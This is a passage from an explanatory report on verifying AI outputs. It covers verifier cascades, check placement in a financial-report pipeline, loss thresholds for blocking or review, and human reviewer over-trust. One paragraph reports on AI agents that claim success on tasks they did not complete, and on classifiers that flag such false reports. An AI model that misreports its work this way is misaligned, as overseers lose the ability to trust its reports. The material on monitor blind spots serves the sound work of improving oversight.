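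In other cascades, the small model decides every case where its confidence is high. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a small entailment model accepts a claim as supported if its confidence is above 0.99, and a language model decides the rest. This design still misses any error that the small model accepts with high confidence. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a similar cascade for harmful content in *GLiNER Guard*. One version of their small classifier takes 0.019 seconds per request, compared with 0.051 for a guard model with 8 billion parameters. But on responses in a multilingual test, its F1 was only 49.9%, while the larger model's was 79.2%, so the cascade depends on the small model having low confidence when it is wrong.

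Do Rosario and Atef simulated a cascade of this kind for checking claims. They kept Jev's verdict when it was confident and used GPT-6 Astra's verdict for the other 29.9% of claims.

| System | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 76.8% | 18% | $0.05 |
| Random 31% sent to Astra | about 80% | about 21% | $2.81 |
| Cascade | 80.8% | 14% to 31% | $2.92 |
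| GPT-6 Astra alone | 85.9% | 27% | $8.93 |

(The cascade's false-alarm range follows from the overlap between the two models. It must reject the 42 supported claims that both rejected, and it cannot reject more than the 91 that at least one rejected.)

The cascade cuts Astra's cost by two thirds and lowers the catch rate by about five points. Sending claims to Astra at random did almost as well, so most of the saving comes from using Astra less often, and Jev's confidence adds little. The best threshold is also uncertain. Do Rosario and Atef refitted it on different parts of the data, and the two most common choices sent 17% and 65% of claims to Astra. A few hundred labelled claims are too few to decide between them.

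A cascade's catch rate can fall when the operator upgrades the model it checks. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), GPT-4o-mini checked school-maths answers from Qwen2.5 models. It passed 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model but 55% of those from a model with 14 billion parameters, probably because a stronger model's remaining errors are more convincing. On harder problems, GPT-4.1 passed only about 5% of a mid-sized model's wrong answers. But it rejected 46% of all the answers when 39% were wrong, which implies it rejected about 15% of the right ones.

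Rajput and colleagues also compared the cascade's estimate of its own error rate with the real rate. In a version that kept retraining the cheap model on its rejected answers, the estimate stayed near 3% while the real rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Retraining made the cheap model worse, but the estimate hardly changed because it came from the same verifier.

### Where to put the checks

Many systems pass text through several models in turn, and a check can run after any of them. Singh and Pawar built such a system for financial reports. The first model extracts figures from company filings, which the other models don't receive. The second calculates ratios and changes, the third writes a report, and the fourth reviews it.

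They ran 140 questions and planted 346 errors in the first model's output, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In their example, Boeing's costs of $63.1 billion become $71.2 billion. The analyst then calculates a rise of 8.3%, and the writer attributes it to supply-chain disruption. The reviewer approves the report, which is consistent but describes a rise that never happened.

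The table compares three versions. The checks are ordinary programs that compare numbers with reference values.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check after each of the first three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than method. But the earlier checks flagged figures for the next model to correct, while the end check could only record errors, so the experiment varied both when the check ran and whether it could lead to corrections. An end check that couldn't lead to corrections was bound to leave the survival rate about the same. A fairer comparison would let the end check send the report back for correction.

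The end check could not alter a report, yet quality was 0.28 points higher with it than with no check, so that difference reflects noise. The fall from 4.16 to 3.93 with the earlier checks is smaller, so it may also be chance. But it could plausibly be real, because in about a third of the cases that the checks caught, the wrong figure disappeared and the right one never replaced it, which left a gap in the report.

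A separate test provides better evidence on timing. GPT-4o looked for the planted errors at every stage without correcting any. It caught 72.0% in the extracted figures, 60.4% after the calculations, 53.2% in the written report and 50.9% after the review. Some of this decline may be due to later models dropping errors, since 39% of the planted errors never reached the final report when there were no checks.

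The same issue affects the claim that 89.3% of errors go undetected once they are in a written report. The third check caught 10.7% of the original 346 errors, or 37. By then only 24.6% of the errors, or 85, were still in the text. If the 37 were among them, the check caught about 44% of the errors it could have caught. The same calculation gives 78% for the first check and 74% for the second, so errors become harder to catch, but the catch rate falls much less steeply than the published rates do.

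The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught only 76.9%. Independent checks with the same individual rates would have caught 89%. Repeating one method at several points mostly finds the same errors again. An operator who can run only one check should put it right after the figures leave the source, while a program can still match them directly. A live service would catch fewer errors than these rates suggest, because it would not have the reference values that these checks used.

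### What to do with a flag

Once a check flags an answer, the system can block it, rewrite it, send it to a person, or tell the user that it doesn't know. Cai and colleagues treat choices of this kind as minimising expected loss. For each action, they multiply the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, then choose the action with the lowest total.

For blocking, let *p* be the probability that the answer is wrong, *M* the cost of delivering a wrong answer and *F* the cost of withholding a right one. Blocking is cheaper when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which gives the threshold:

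*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a wrong answer costs $50 and a withheld right answer costs $2, the system should block any answer with more than a 3.8% chance of being wrong.

Suppose a human reviewer can check the answer for $1 and catches 90% of errors. Review then costs 1 + 5*p* dollars on average, including the cost of the 10% of wrong answers that still get through. Delivering the answer without review is cheapest if *p* is below 2.2%, review is cheapest between 2.2% and 14.3%, and blocking is cheapest above that. Telling the user that the system doesn't know costs about the same as blocking if it replaces the whole answer, but less if the system can remove one doubtful claim and keep the rest.

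In the cardiology study, rewriting flagged claims repaired 64% of the real hallucinations but turned 20% of the wrongly flagged claims into errors. At those rates, rewriting reduces the number of errors only if more than about 24% of flags are correct. It also needs a source that contains the right answer, so it works better for a wrong drug dose than for an invented study.

All these thresholds depend on the detector's scores being well calibrated, but Jev's scores sometimes are not. Of the claims that Jev gave about a 5% chance of being supported, 29% were supported.

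### What reviewers can handle

In practice, the number of answers people have time to read often sets the threshold. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looks at AI agents that report success on a task they have not completed. A small classifier ranked the runs by how suspicious they looked. Reading the top 5% would find 51% of the false reports, and reading the top 10% would find 72%, though half of those flags would be false alarms. In 1,000 runs, that is about 35 real cases in the first 50 flags and 15 in the next 50. A slower check isn't always better. The best judge model took about 4 seconds per run, compared with 1 millisecond for the classifier, but found only 13% of the false reports in its top 10%.

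*HalluPeer* (2026) shows how much extra reading it can take to catch the last few errors. Experts had found hallucinations in 20 of 1,161 scientific peer reviews. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of them with about three false alarms. A smaller model trained for the task caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews. Finding the last three means reading 252 more reviews, or 84 for each one. That is worthwhile only if missing a hallucination is worse than reading 84 more reviews. With only 20 cases, the smaller model's true catch rate could be as low as 83%.

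Reviewers are imperfect detectors too. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people who work with automated aids may follow wrong advice or overlook problems that the aid did not flag. Frequent false alarms can instead lead people to ignore the aid altogether. Explanations can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it only when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

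*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measures the effects of over-trust, apparently using language models as reviewers. When reviewers were told that 3% of the drafts contained errors, although the real rate was 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When told the real rate, they always looked something up, and no wrong figure got through. Over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but led to an average of 135 minutes of later damage, based on the study's assumption that each error causes 600 minutes of damage. People may respond differently, but the result suggests that it is risky to show reviewers a dashboard with an uncorrected error rate.

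Asking reviewers to decide before they see the detector's verdict reduces over-reliance, although *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that people like such designs less. The paper also reports that researchers rarely test whether users of systems with human checkpoints trust output they haven't checked. An operator can test its reviewers by adding known errors to their queue, but these may be easier to find than real errors, so the measured catch rate is likely to be too high.
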